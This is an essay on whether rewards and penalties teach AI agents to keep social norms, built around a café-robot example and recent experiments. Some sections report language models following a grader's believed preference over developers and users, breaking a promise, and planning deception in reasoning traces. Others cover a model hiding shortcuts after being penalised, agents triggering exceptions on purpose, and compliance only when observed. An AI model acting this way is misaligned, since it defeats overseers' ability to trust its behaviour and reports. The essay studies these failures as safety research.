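A strict ranking puts the clumsy robot first, but the reward does so only if the penalty *c* is above 53. If the nimble robot pushes in on one visit in a thousand, *c* has to be above 503. However large the penalty is, the nimble robot earns the higher reward if it breaks the norm rarely enough.

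This supports the premise that a reward can only weigh a norm, but the same paper also shows that for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes it the best. A reward can therefore make perfect queueing the best policy, even though it can't rank all the imperfect policies correctly. That ranking matters because training seldom finds the best policy in complicated environments.

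Baum and colleagues accept that a strict ranking stops gains from outweighing norms. They object that it fixes the same priorities in every context, that practical methods allow some tolerance, and that the agent still counts only the violations someone noticed. A strict ranking handles the last problem better than they suggest. If people notice half of all violations, a robot that pushes in gets half a violation counted against it on average, which is more than it gets for queueing, so it queues. Only a violation that nobody would ever notice counts the same as queueing. The drawback of this strictness is paralysis, as with the self-driving car that stays in its garage.

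### A penalty that adjusts itself

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on violations and lets an algorithm find the penalty. The agent maximises its task return *V*₀ on condition that its rate of violations *V*₁ is at most *d*. The usual method is to maximise

$$V_0(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_1(\pi)-d\big)$$

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, works as the penalty. It rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent stays below it.

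Suppose the café owner tolerates one violation per hundred visits, λ starts at zero, and after each visit it changes by the number of violations minus 0.01. The robot pushes in four times, which brings λ to 3.96. Pushing in saves 3 points, so the robot starts to queue, and λ falls by 0.01 per visit. After about 96 visits it is back to 3. The robot pushes in once more, λ jumps to nearly 4, and the next violation comes about a hundred visits later. If the queue grew to 80 steps, pushing in would save 7 points, and a few violations would raise λ above 7 without anyone adjusting it.

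Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can achieve things that fixed weights cannot. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that the agent learns to do this. They instead make λ part of the agent's state and keep updating it while the agent runs, and the guarantee holds only as long as the updates continue.

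A multiplier therefore handles unforeseen stakes better than a fixed penalty does, and Brennan, Lo and Zhao's result about agents with fixed weights doesn't apply to it. But somebody has to keep counting violations after training, and the multiplier responds only to those they notice. The guarantee also assumes that some policy can stay strictly below the limit, which is impossible if the limit is zero. And the limit applies to the long-run average, so any one customer may still see the robot push in. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about Safe RLHF, which trains language models using a multiplier to keep harm below a limit. They call the multiplier a shadow price because it enforces the constraint only in expectation.

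### What the network may have learned anyway

The café figures all describe the policy that earns the most reward, but a trained network may do something else. A robot trained only on 40-step queues, with every violation noticed, has learned to go to the back of the line. It may well do the same at an 80-step queue, even though pushing in would now earn more, because it might never have learned to compare the two options.

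This reply challenges the second half of the premise about weighing, that an agent chooses by comparing gains with losses. Baum and colleagues limit their claim to what the training objective contains and selects for, and they allow that something like a constraint might emerge inside a network. Leibo and colleagues' account of implicit norms suggests one way this could happen, in which repetition turns a rule into a habit that argument no longer changes.

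Baum and colleagues' answer depends on their last premise. Nothing in the objective favours a network that treats the norm as a constraint, and no behavioural test can show that a network does so, because one that complies only when it predicts that a violation would be noticed would pass the same test. Researchers might be able to distinguish the two by examining the network's internal workings, but they usually check such methods against observed behaviour, which can't separate the two cases. They can also check the methods on models deliberately trained to comply only under observation, though a network that learned the same policy without being deliberately trained to do so may have different internal workings.

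How much this matters depends on the norm. A café owner who has watched the robot queue properly for a month can reasonably trust it to keep doing so, because the worst outcome is a few annoyed customers. A bank would want better evidence before letting an agent move money.

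## Whether penalised agents keep to a norm's purpose

An agent can follow the wording of a norm and avoid penalties while still doing what the norm is meant to prevent. Suppose the café robot may go ahead of anyone who waves it on, an exception meant for customers who are happy to wait. The robot learns that if it rolls up close behind people with its motors humming, they get uncomfortable and wave it past. If there are five people in line and the robot needs three steps to get each one to wave it past, it reaches the counter in 25 steps and earns 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points. Queueing earns 6, and pushing in earns 4 after the penalty of 5.

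The remedies for outweighed penalties do not help here, because the robot has not violated the norm. Raising the penalty to 5,000 would leave the 7.5 points unchanged, and ranking the norm strictly above the task would make no difference either.

### Escaping a norm through its exceptions

An agent can formally adhere to a norm but get round its purpose through a loophole, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Some people did so during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose partly because owners could go out to walk their dogs. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, was not avoiding the norm by walking the dog, so whether a walk counts as avoidance depends on how and why the exception came to apply.

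In one of the thesis's examples, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but may eat an adjacent orange ghost to protect itself. The agent earns points for eating ghosts, so it has a reason to seek out orange ones. Logicians have discussed such cases since the 1990s, but according to Alcaraz, researchers working on norms in reinforcement learning have ignored them.

Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function but does badly at what the designer wanted. An agent that avoids a norm may do its task well, but not in the way the designer expected. The two are hard to tell apart when the norm is part of the reward function, because a loophole in the norm is then also a flaw in the reward function.

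To define avoidance precisely, Alcaraz uses one function for compliance, *C*, and one for defeat, *D*. *C* is 0 if the agent does what the norm asks and −1 if it doesn't. *D* is −1 if an exception has defeated the norm and 0 otherwise. The function for violations, *V*, combines them:

$$V=\min(0,\;C-D)$$

| What the robot does | *C* | *D* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes in | −1 | 0 | −1 |
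| Goes ahead after a customer waves it on | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stays in line although a customer waves it on | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A penalty based on *V* is the same for a robot that a customer waves on and one that pestered its way forward. To distinguish the two cases, the agent also has to learn how likely each action is to lead to an exception. It is responsible for an exception if it could have chosen an action that made the exception less likely. If hanging back leads to a wave 10% of the time and crowding people leads to one 90% of the time, a robot that crowds them is responsible for the wave. The agent remembers this and is penalised for going ahead, even though *V* is 0.

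These estimates use the worst value expected along a route instead of the sum of the values. Once an exception applies, *D* is −1 at every later step, so a sum would make an agent look more responsible just because its route was longer.

When an exception defeats a norm, Alcaraz excuses the agent from complying in two cases. In the first, the agent did not cause the exception and has no compliant way to reach its goal. In the second, the agent caused the exception while pursuing a different goal by fully compliant means, and could not have reached that goal without causing it. The formal definition requires both excuses at once, but in the thesis's explanation and tests either one is enough.

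### Six small tests

Alcaraz tested three ways of preventing norm avoidance in six environments, each with only a few states and no randomness. The environments differ in whether the agent caused the exception, whether it has a compliant route to its goal, and whether it has a second goal that it can reach only by causing the exception.

All three methods rank the agent's objectives strictly and start with the fewest violations:

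- Lex then minimises non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused, and after that maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two objectives just before reward. The agent tries to reach as many goals as possible, and then to minimise non-compliance of any kind.
- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C, but forgives exceptions that the agent caused while pursuing another goal by compliant means.

The table shows which of them chose the conduct that Alcaraz considers correct, along with a policy that only maximises the task reward.

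| Situation | Correct conduct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no other route | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared energy pool. It could take too little on purpose | Take the normal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
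| The same, but it takes too little because it gives energy to its neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for more passengers and then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is a goal in its own right | Wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex is enough when the agent would create an exception only for its own benefit, so it would stop the café robot from crowding people. Lex fails in the second test. Because the agent did not block the road, Lex lets it use the pavement even though there is another route. Lex-C corrects this but, unlike Lex, requires the designer to label the agent's goals. Only Lex-O lets the agent buy energy after sharing with its neighbours. Alcaraz concedes that people may disagree about that case and suggests Lex-C for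 those who do.

Lex-C and Lex-O also treat every permission as a last resort. If a customer waves the robot on without any pressure, the robot will decline, because it can still get its coffee by queueing, which involves less non-compliance. Treating permission this way makes sense for driving on pavements, but it would be odd in a café, where people who make such offers expect them to be accepted.

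The six tests are weaker evidence about penalties than they appear in the table. The policy that only maximises reward broke the norm outright in three of them, so evidently no penalty had deterred it. An agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward would be a more useful comparison. The thesis contains one such agent, the taxi that waited until evening to speed, and it is better evidence than the six tests that agents which avoid violations will look for exceptions.

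If the environment involved randomness, a strict reading of the definition would make the robot responsible for any wave it received, because it could have prevented the wave by staying out of the café. Alcaraz again suggests a margin of tolerance. The methods also hold an agent responsible only for exceptions it causes itself, so two robots could avoid the penalty by taking turns waving each other to the front. Alcaraz leaves such collaboration to future work.

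### The spirit of a norm

Even a complete list of loopholes would describe only ways of missing the norm's purpose, not the purpose itself. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that no existing approach to machine ethics, whether based on logic or data, has taken on this problem. Rigid interpretations often miss the spirit of a norm, and Arnold and Scheutz think making that spirit explicit can be critical. They consider purely data-driven techniques, including reinforcement learning, inadequate for robots that interact with people in real time.

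The café example shows how data can fail to reveal a norm's purpose. Suppose that in a thousand recorded visits, customers sometimes wave each other on, and nobody ever pressures them to do it. The recordings fit both the rule "you may go ahead if someone waves you on" and the rule "you may go ahead if someone freely waves you on". The two rules differ only when someone has applied pressure, and the recordings contain no such case.

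Alcaraz is more optimistic. If demonstrators do not avoid norms, an agent that learns from their behaviour should not do so either. Inverse reinforcement learning gives some support to this, because it can learn from loopholes that people leave unused. Assume that customers value coffee and time as the robot does, and that they choose between queueing for 6 points and crowding for 7.5. If they had no objection to crowding, the share who crowd would be

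$$\frac{e^{7.5}}{e^{6}+e^{7.5}}\approx0.82$$

If only 5% of people crowd, the method estimates their penalty for crowding at about 1.5 + ln 19 ≈ 4.4 points, and a robot with that reward would queue.

But this works only for loopholes the demonstrators could have used. If the café lets robots with a low battery go first, so that they don't break down and block the floor, the robot can run its battery down before it arrives. Customers have no batteries, so no recording shows one declining to do this. The designer must also have allowed the reward to depend on crowding. And demonstrators do sometimes exploit exceptions, as in the lockdown dogs example.

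Arnold and Scheutz want to combine learning from data with common-sense inference. The café robot might infer that the exception exists for customers who are content to wait, and conclude that a wave from someone it has cornered doesn't count. Scheutz and Little see a related advantage in explicit norms, which let an agent represent a conflict between two norms rather than only a choice of actions.

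The robot would still need to know which purpose to infer, and customers may not agree on one. A freely given wave is harmless if the queue exists to prevent quarrels, but if it exists so that people are served in order of arrival, a wave from the person at the front is unfair to everyone behind. Arnold and Scheutz had earlier doubted, in *Extended Norms* (2022), whether either learned preferences or explicit norms would be enough when robots deal with real people.

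### Language models that side with the grader

When a company trains a language model by reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores its outputs. The grader is a proxy for what the developers want, much as the labelling function is a proxy for the queueing norm. A model that follows the developers' purpose behaves identically to one that follows the grader's verdict as long as the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these models apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

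Their method changes those beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents imply that the grader prefers one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite, while the other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no described behaviour to imitate. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whose preference they follow.

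Højmark and colleagues used training to teach the model the grader's preference, because a capable model that reads about this preference in its instructions may suspect a test. They made the preference conflict with what users want, because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users want the same.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests. They attribute this to the model's training, since the model they started from already favoured the grader. The method might still exaggerate how much a model prefers graders to users, but that would not explain why the preference grows during training.

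Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader rather than users, leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests but weaker and mixed on the other two. The researchers checked other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing documents better, and found none that adequately accounted for the increase.

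Quotation marks have no moral importance, so they also tested whether the model would keep a promise. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
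|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only those runs might conclude that training had made the model honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

The difference between the two beliefs is more informative than the individual percentages. All the documents discussed honesty, which probably made the early checkpoint more honest under both beliefs, so the percentages are not estimates of how often the model normally breaks promises. The checkpoint also had no safety training, so the version of o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently.

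One of the late checkpoint's reasoning traces contains a plan to make the promise and then use the tool, and describes this as deception. Alcaraz argues that norm avoidance should be easier to prevent in machines than in people because artificial agents cannot have insincere intentions. That may be true of a Q-learning agent on a grid, but the trace makes it hard to maintain for this model.

Training that rewards cheating strengthens the tendency to follow the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of two other models that outside researchers had trained to exploit flaws in their reward. On one style question, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

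A penalty can also teach a model to hide what the penalty was meant to stop. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that accidentally penalised a model for openly discussing shortcuts in its reasoning. Such discussion fell by 61%, but signs of actual shortcuts rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

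### From grids to language models

The grid and language-model experiments have different weaknesses as evidence. On a grid, the designer knows the norm, its purpose and the best policy exactly, so nobody can mistake avoidance for a failure to learn. But the designer also created the loophole and set the rewards so that agents gain by using it. The o3 checkpoints come from a real training run at a large company, and nobody designed them to seek reward. But they broke their promise outright instead of looking for an exception to it, so the experiment does not show norm avoidance.

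The agents also learn their behaviour differently. A Q-learning agent has no concept of a grader and finds a loophole by trying it and receiving the reward. The late o3 checkpoint acted on a belief it had acquired from documents, although it had never been rewarded for acting on that belief. A language model might therefore use a loophole the first time it encounters one.

The results support the fairly narrow claim that rewards and penalties steer an agent towards whatever the designer scores, whether or not that serves the purpose behind the score. They do not show how often this leads to norm avoidance in practice, or that Alcaraz's remedies would work for language models. On a grid, counting provoked exceptions against the agent closes the loophole, but a reward-seeking language model might treat that count as one more thing the grader checks, and provoke exceptions whenever it believes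 that nobody is counting.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Nobody appears to have tested a language model on a norm with an exception that the model can bring about itself. The method of Højmark and colleagues would suit such a test. Researchers could train a model to run the café robot in simulation, rewarding fast coffee and penalising pushing in. In these cafés, crowding people would never make them wave, so the model could not learn the loophole from reward. Researchers would then train two copies of the model on documents with opposite claims about what the grader checks and what the café's owner cares about, and put both copies in cafés where crowding does make people wave.

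| What drives the model | Grader checks the wording, owner cares about the purpose | Grader checks the purpose, owner cares only about the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The norm's purpose | Hangs back | Hangs back |
| The owner's wishes | Hangs back | Crowds people |
| The grader's verdict | Crowds people | Hangs back |
| Speed, within the norm's wording | Crowds people | Crowds people |

Some customers in the test would also have to wave the robot ahead without being pressured. A robot that never goes ahead of anyone may have failed to learn the exception, like the Pac-Man agents that left permitted ghosts uneaten. A robot shows that it can tell the difference only if it accepts offers made freely and does not pressure customers into making them. The test should also include a different kind of loophole, such as the low battery, in case the model has only learned to avoid standing close to people.

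Researchers could repeat the test with two more groups of models, one that had also read an explanation of why people queue and one that had lost points for provoked exceptions during training. If only the models that had read the explanation hung back in both columns, that would favour Arnold and Scheutz's view that the spirit of a norm has to be made explicit. If the models with the extra penalty also hung back, including with the low battery, a better-designed penalty would have been enough. Testing several checkpoints from each group would show whether further training with the task reward undoes the effect.

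## Whether agents can learn a norm that nobody has stated

A robot new to a café may not know the norms there. Suppose the regulars form a line that starts two steps to the left of the counter and runs straight back, and there is no sign explaining this. The robot has to work out the norm from where people stand and what happens to anyone who stands elsewhere.

### Familiar norms that nobody mentions

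An easier test leaves a well-known norm out of the instructions. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that take images as well as text (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) on errands in 550 simulated scenes. A model could complete each errand with or without breaking an unstated norm. In one task, the model had to collect a toy from a pickup point where people were already waiting in line.

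The models completed 67.4% of the errands but followed the norm in only 24.7% of trials. They waited their turn at the pickup point 9.3% of the time. Across all tasks, a general reminder, such as one to follow traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. In the queue, telling the models not to cut in line raised compliance to only 32.0%, slightly less than the general reminder did.

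The models probably knew most of these norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that several models predict the consensus on everyday behaviour more accurately than nearly all individual people. But they often seem to miss when a norm applies. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000, its compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A short description of the relevant facts, for example that several people were standing in an ordered line, raised it to 67.1%. However, whoever wrote the descriptions knew which facts mattered, and one description included an instruction to consider whether to enter a bedroom, so some of the gain may have come from hints.

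A model that joins the line in this test may have inferred the custom from the people in front of it, or it may have already learned about queues from its training data. A high score therefore would not show that the model can learn a norm by observation. Testing for that ability requires norms that don't appear in the training data.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

*NormGym*, which Gillian Hadfield developed with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, uses 50 invented norms of four kinds. Its agents act on a grid with ten possible layouts, including a café, a bank and a library.

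| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue from two steps left of the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

Nobody outside the simulation follows these norms, so a newcomer can't recall them. What it has read about queues may even mislead it, because it will expect a straight queue.

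Each community has 6 to 10 agents, including the newcomer. The newcomer has an errand with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a certain door. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision it causes and 20 for breaking the norm. The environment doesn't block violations, but when an agent breaks the norm, everyone can see a red cross on it for one step. Simple planning programs control the other agents. Most of these agents follow the norm, but at least one ignores it so that the newcomer has violations to learn from.

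The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. If it runs on a language model, it writes down its best guess at the norm after each decision, along with its confidence. It then can't change its last guess and has to rely on it in three errands in the café and three in a layout it has never seen. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so an agent that just heads for its goal will fail. Joint success means reaching both goals without any violations.

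| Newcomer, tested in the café | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | Joint success, all norms | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
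| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the norms once it knew them, so its main difficulty was finding out what they were. Four smaller models had joint success rates of 3.3% or less, but they also completed at most half of their tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they learn norms. What the better models learned mostly carried over to unseen layouts, where Claude Opus 5 still scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7%.

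The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it reports the best result for each norm rather than an average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm had about four attempts. If each attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88), so the typical participant may have done no better than Claude Opus 5.

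The language models also had an advantage, because their instructions said that a social norm might apply and asked them to infer it. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) measured how much such a hint helps. Models read a group chat whose members all followed an unstated local norm, such as answering bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy, and then wrote the next message. Averaged over eight models, the reply fitted the norm in 33.2% of scenarios without a hint, and in 46.1% when the instructions mentioned that there might be a repeated pattern or norm.

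The hint's effect varied widely between models. It raised Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%, made little difference to GPT-5.5, and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1 by 10.5 points. With only 38 scenarios, these figures are rough. Still, a café robot gets no such hint, and some models that could infer a local norm evidently don't do so without one.

### What a bare penalty teaches

*NormGym* also tested agents that learn from reward alone. For each norm, a deep Q-network trained from scratch in the café for a million steps. One version read the map as a list of numbers, and the other used a convolutional network, which is better at detecting spatial patterns. The researchers trained each version with and without the penalties for violations and collisions.

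| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Without penalties, the agents finished almost every errand but usually broke the norm on the way. Adding penalties stopped them from finishing errands and hardly improved their compliance. Joint success with penalties was zero for the procedure and coordination norms, which include all the queues.

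The reward was correct, but the agents failed to find the policy that maximizes it. The penalty for one violation equals the reward for both goals combined and exceeds what an agent could save by taking a shortcut, so the policy with the highest return completes the errand and keeps the norm. Because the agents didn't find that policy, a designer could set every number correctly and still get a useless robot. By contrast, the café robot that pushed in because the queue was too long had correctly learned a faulty reward.

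An agent can learn from a penalty that a step was wrong, but not why. Suppose the robot steps towards the counter and loses 20 points. The penalty could be for the square it entered, the direction it came from, the number of the turn, having also moved on the turn before, or the colour of its shirt. Even a learner that knew all 50 candidate norms would need at least six yes-or-no answers to be sure of identifying the right one, because five answers can distinguish only 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. Such a learner could rule out candidates after each step, whether or not the step was penalised.

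A Q-network has no list of candidate norms. Each penalty only lowers its value estimate for the penalised action in similar states. The most obvious thing the penalised actions have in common is that they are moves. Waiting is almost always safe, and an agent that waits through an entire 200-step training episode loses 20 points, the same as for one violation. In the café tests, the agents trained with penalties waited on about 55% of their steps, and in about a fifth of those tests they waited on every step.

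The collision penalty probably contributed to the agents' timidity, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the norm penalty. Timidity was only part of the problem, because agents that moved more still hadn't learned the norm. When the researchers added 6 points for each step towards the goal and took away 6 for each step back, task success rose to 39.0% for the plain network and 54.7% for the convolutional one, while joint success was 8.7% and 7.3%.

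Penalties can teach a norm under better conditions. The Pac-Man agents that learned to leave ghosts alone had up to 20 million steps of training, and researchers searched for suitable penalties. Eating a ghost is also a distinct event, whereas standing in the wrong part of a crooked queue looks much like standing in the right part. But even a million steps is far more experience than a new robot could collect in a café, and the language models had only 200 steps.

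### Learning from other people's mistakes

The language models' guesses about the norms improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they watched other agents comply. The guesses barely improved after the first 50 steps, even though the models kept breaking norms and losing points.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. The simulation marks every violation, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the inference, but the model's instructions did not say that every violation would be marked. The model dropped the inference only when it was penalised itself.

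Most of the human participants said they relied on watching others, or on both watching and their own mistakes. A café robot that learned by watching could find out about the queue without pushing in first.

Part of the models' weakness may come from how the test handles memory. The model's record covers its last ten steps, including where the other agents were, and up to five earlier steps on which it was penalised. Other agents' penalties appear only in the current image, not in the record. A model that did not revise its guess immediately therefore lost that evidence, though its own penalties stayed in the record.

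Memory makes a large difference in a related test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score to letting it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories instead of dropping them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

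A model this good at discovering hidden rules might do much better than 55.3% as a newcomer, especially with a fuller memory. But the puzzle games test whether a player can discover how a world works. In the café, the robot is able to walk to the counter even when it isn't allowed to, and it can learn that it isn't allowed only from how the customers behave and react.

### Training and copying

*NormGym* also tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using reinforcement learning. It trained the model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with a separate version for each family. The best training combined choosing a permitted action with judging whether another agent's move would break the norm. This raised the model's accuracy at judging such moves from 53.4% to 83.6% on norms it had never seen.

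Little of this carried over to the full task. Joint success on the unseen norms rose from zero to 13.7% (7 of 51 test episodes), and the trained models still hardly changed their guesses after watching others. They could judge a move when asked, but they didn't use that ability to learn from the agents around them. A larger model might respond better to the same training.

An agent that copies others instead of inferring the norm may also copy habits that the norm doesn't require. Wynn and colleagues placed a newcomer in an online debate whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Anyone else received the reply "No response." Newcomers that only remembered earlier debates rarely learned the norm. They did better when a second model edited their messages to fit the group's, but this model also copied individual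 members' quirks.

The copying continued even when it hurt performance. Wynn and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and gave some members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. With the strongest editing model, both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when it puts them at a disadvantage. A robot that learned like these models might join the queue but also copy one regular customer's habit of studying the menu for two minutes.

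GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check in *NormGym*. The researchers took eight norms it had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door. The model still had perfect scores on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. However, these were norms it found easy, and a red cross gives an agent much more information than "No response."

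Even successful newcomers picked up extra rules. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules were neither stated nor implied by the real norm. In one case, it described a crooked queue correctly but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. Following such extra rules doesn't count as a violation, so it affects the scores only when it stops an agent from finishing its errand.

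### How the approaches fare

These results are most encouraging for the approach of writing norms down, since telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its joint success. But someone has to know the norm first, and a clear statement is sometimes not enough, because some models cut in line even after being told not to. Measurable proxies would not have helped with the crooked queues, since people stand equally far apart whether the line bends left or right.

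The 173 ignored moves show that what people do can reveal an unstated norm even when a learner misses it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method, which weighs candidate rules against each observed action, would have made good use of that evidence, but it needs a list of candidate rules. *NormGym* did not test this method or any form of inverse reinforcement learning.

Hadfield and others who want agents to infer norms from sanctions have good evidence that current models do this poorly, but not yet good evidence that training can fix it. The test was also easier than a real café would be, because the norm never changed and each violation brought an immediate, public mark on the right agent. In a café, a glare may come late, from only one customer, and be meant for somebody else.

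These experiments mostly don't test the argument that rewards only teach agents to weigh the penalty for breaking a norm against the gain. Every violation was noticed and drew a penalty larger than any possible gain, and in the final tests the instructions told the models to comply. Zhao and colleagues come closer, because their models had a goal and no reward or penalty was attached to the norm. When the instructions stated the norm, the share of trials that failed because the model overlooked it fell from 47.3% to 12.5%, while the share that failed because the model sacrificed either the norm or the goal for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

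## What happens to a trained agent when the norm changes

Every norm in *NormGym* stayed the same throughout the newcomer's time there. But a café robot may work for years, and its café's norms can change in that time. If the café switches to phone orders, a robot that spent a year learning to queue at the counter will keep queuing there, as it was trained to, and get in people's way.

### Four kinds of change

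The new ordering system changes the rule itself. Feedback can also change when the rule stays the same, and the right response depends on why the feedback changed.

| What changes | In the café | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Customers now order by phone and wait at their tables | Stop queueing |
| The community | The robot moves to a café where people crowd round the counter, and may later move back | Follow the local custom and remember the old one |
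| How people react | The regulars get used to the robot and no longer glare when it pushes in | Keep queueing |
| Other learning agents | Several new robots learn to push in, so waiting takes longer | Keep queueing, as long as customers still expect it |

The reward is the same whether customers mind violations less or just object to them less often. Suppose they mind as much as ever but now object to half of violations, down from 80%. A penalty of 5 per objection deters the robot only while customers object to more than 60% of violations, so the robot starts to push in.

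*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) points out that when several agents learn at once, each makes the environment nonstationary for the others. This can erode a norm even if nobody decided to drop it. For example, a robot that loses 5 points for pushing in will queue for up to 60 steps. If it faces a 40-step wait and three other robots push in ahead of it, adding ten steps each, its wait grows to 70 steps and it will push in too. A single robot can also change the norm, for example by pushing in until people stop objecting.

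### Why ordinary training assumes that nothing changes

A Markov decision process has a single reward function, so the same action in the same state earns the same average reward whenever the agent takes it. Q-learning depends on this when it uses past rewards to estimate future ones. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best policy also requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, so later rewards hardly change the estimates. Many designers also stop training before they deploy the agent, and after that people's disapproval no longer changes its policy.

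A designer who foresees the change can avoid the problem by adding a state variable for how the café takes orders. "Queue if people order at the counter, sit down if they order by phone" is then one fixed norm with two conditions. This works only if the robot can tell which condition holds, perhaps by reading a sign.

Stored experience is another problem. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a record of past steps that they sample at random during training. Each entry contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward the agent received at the time. After the café changes its rule, the robot still trains on old rewards for queueing. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) warns that when rewards or the workings of the environment change, old experience quickly becomes outdated and can mislead learning.

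Discarding old experience is not always better than keeping it. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) trained a simulated walking robot and then altered its motors. They compared three agents: one kept its whole history, one kept only its newest 10,000 steps, and one kept a varied sample of old and new experience. The table shows their average scores after the change.

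| Change to the motors | Whole history | Newest steps only | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently weaker | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Alternating between weak and normal | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| None | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Forgetting helped after permanent changes and hurt when the old conditions returned. These experiments changed how the robot's body responded, not its reward, but a designer also has to choose whether an agent should forget old norms. For example, a robot that moves back and forth between two cafés with different norms should keep what it learned in the first.

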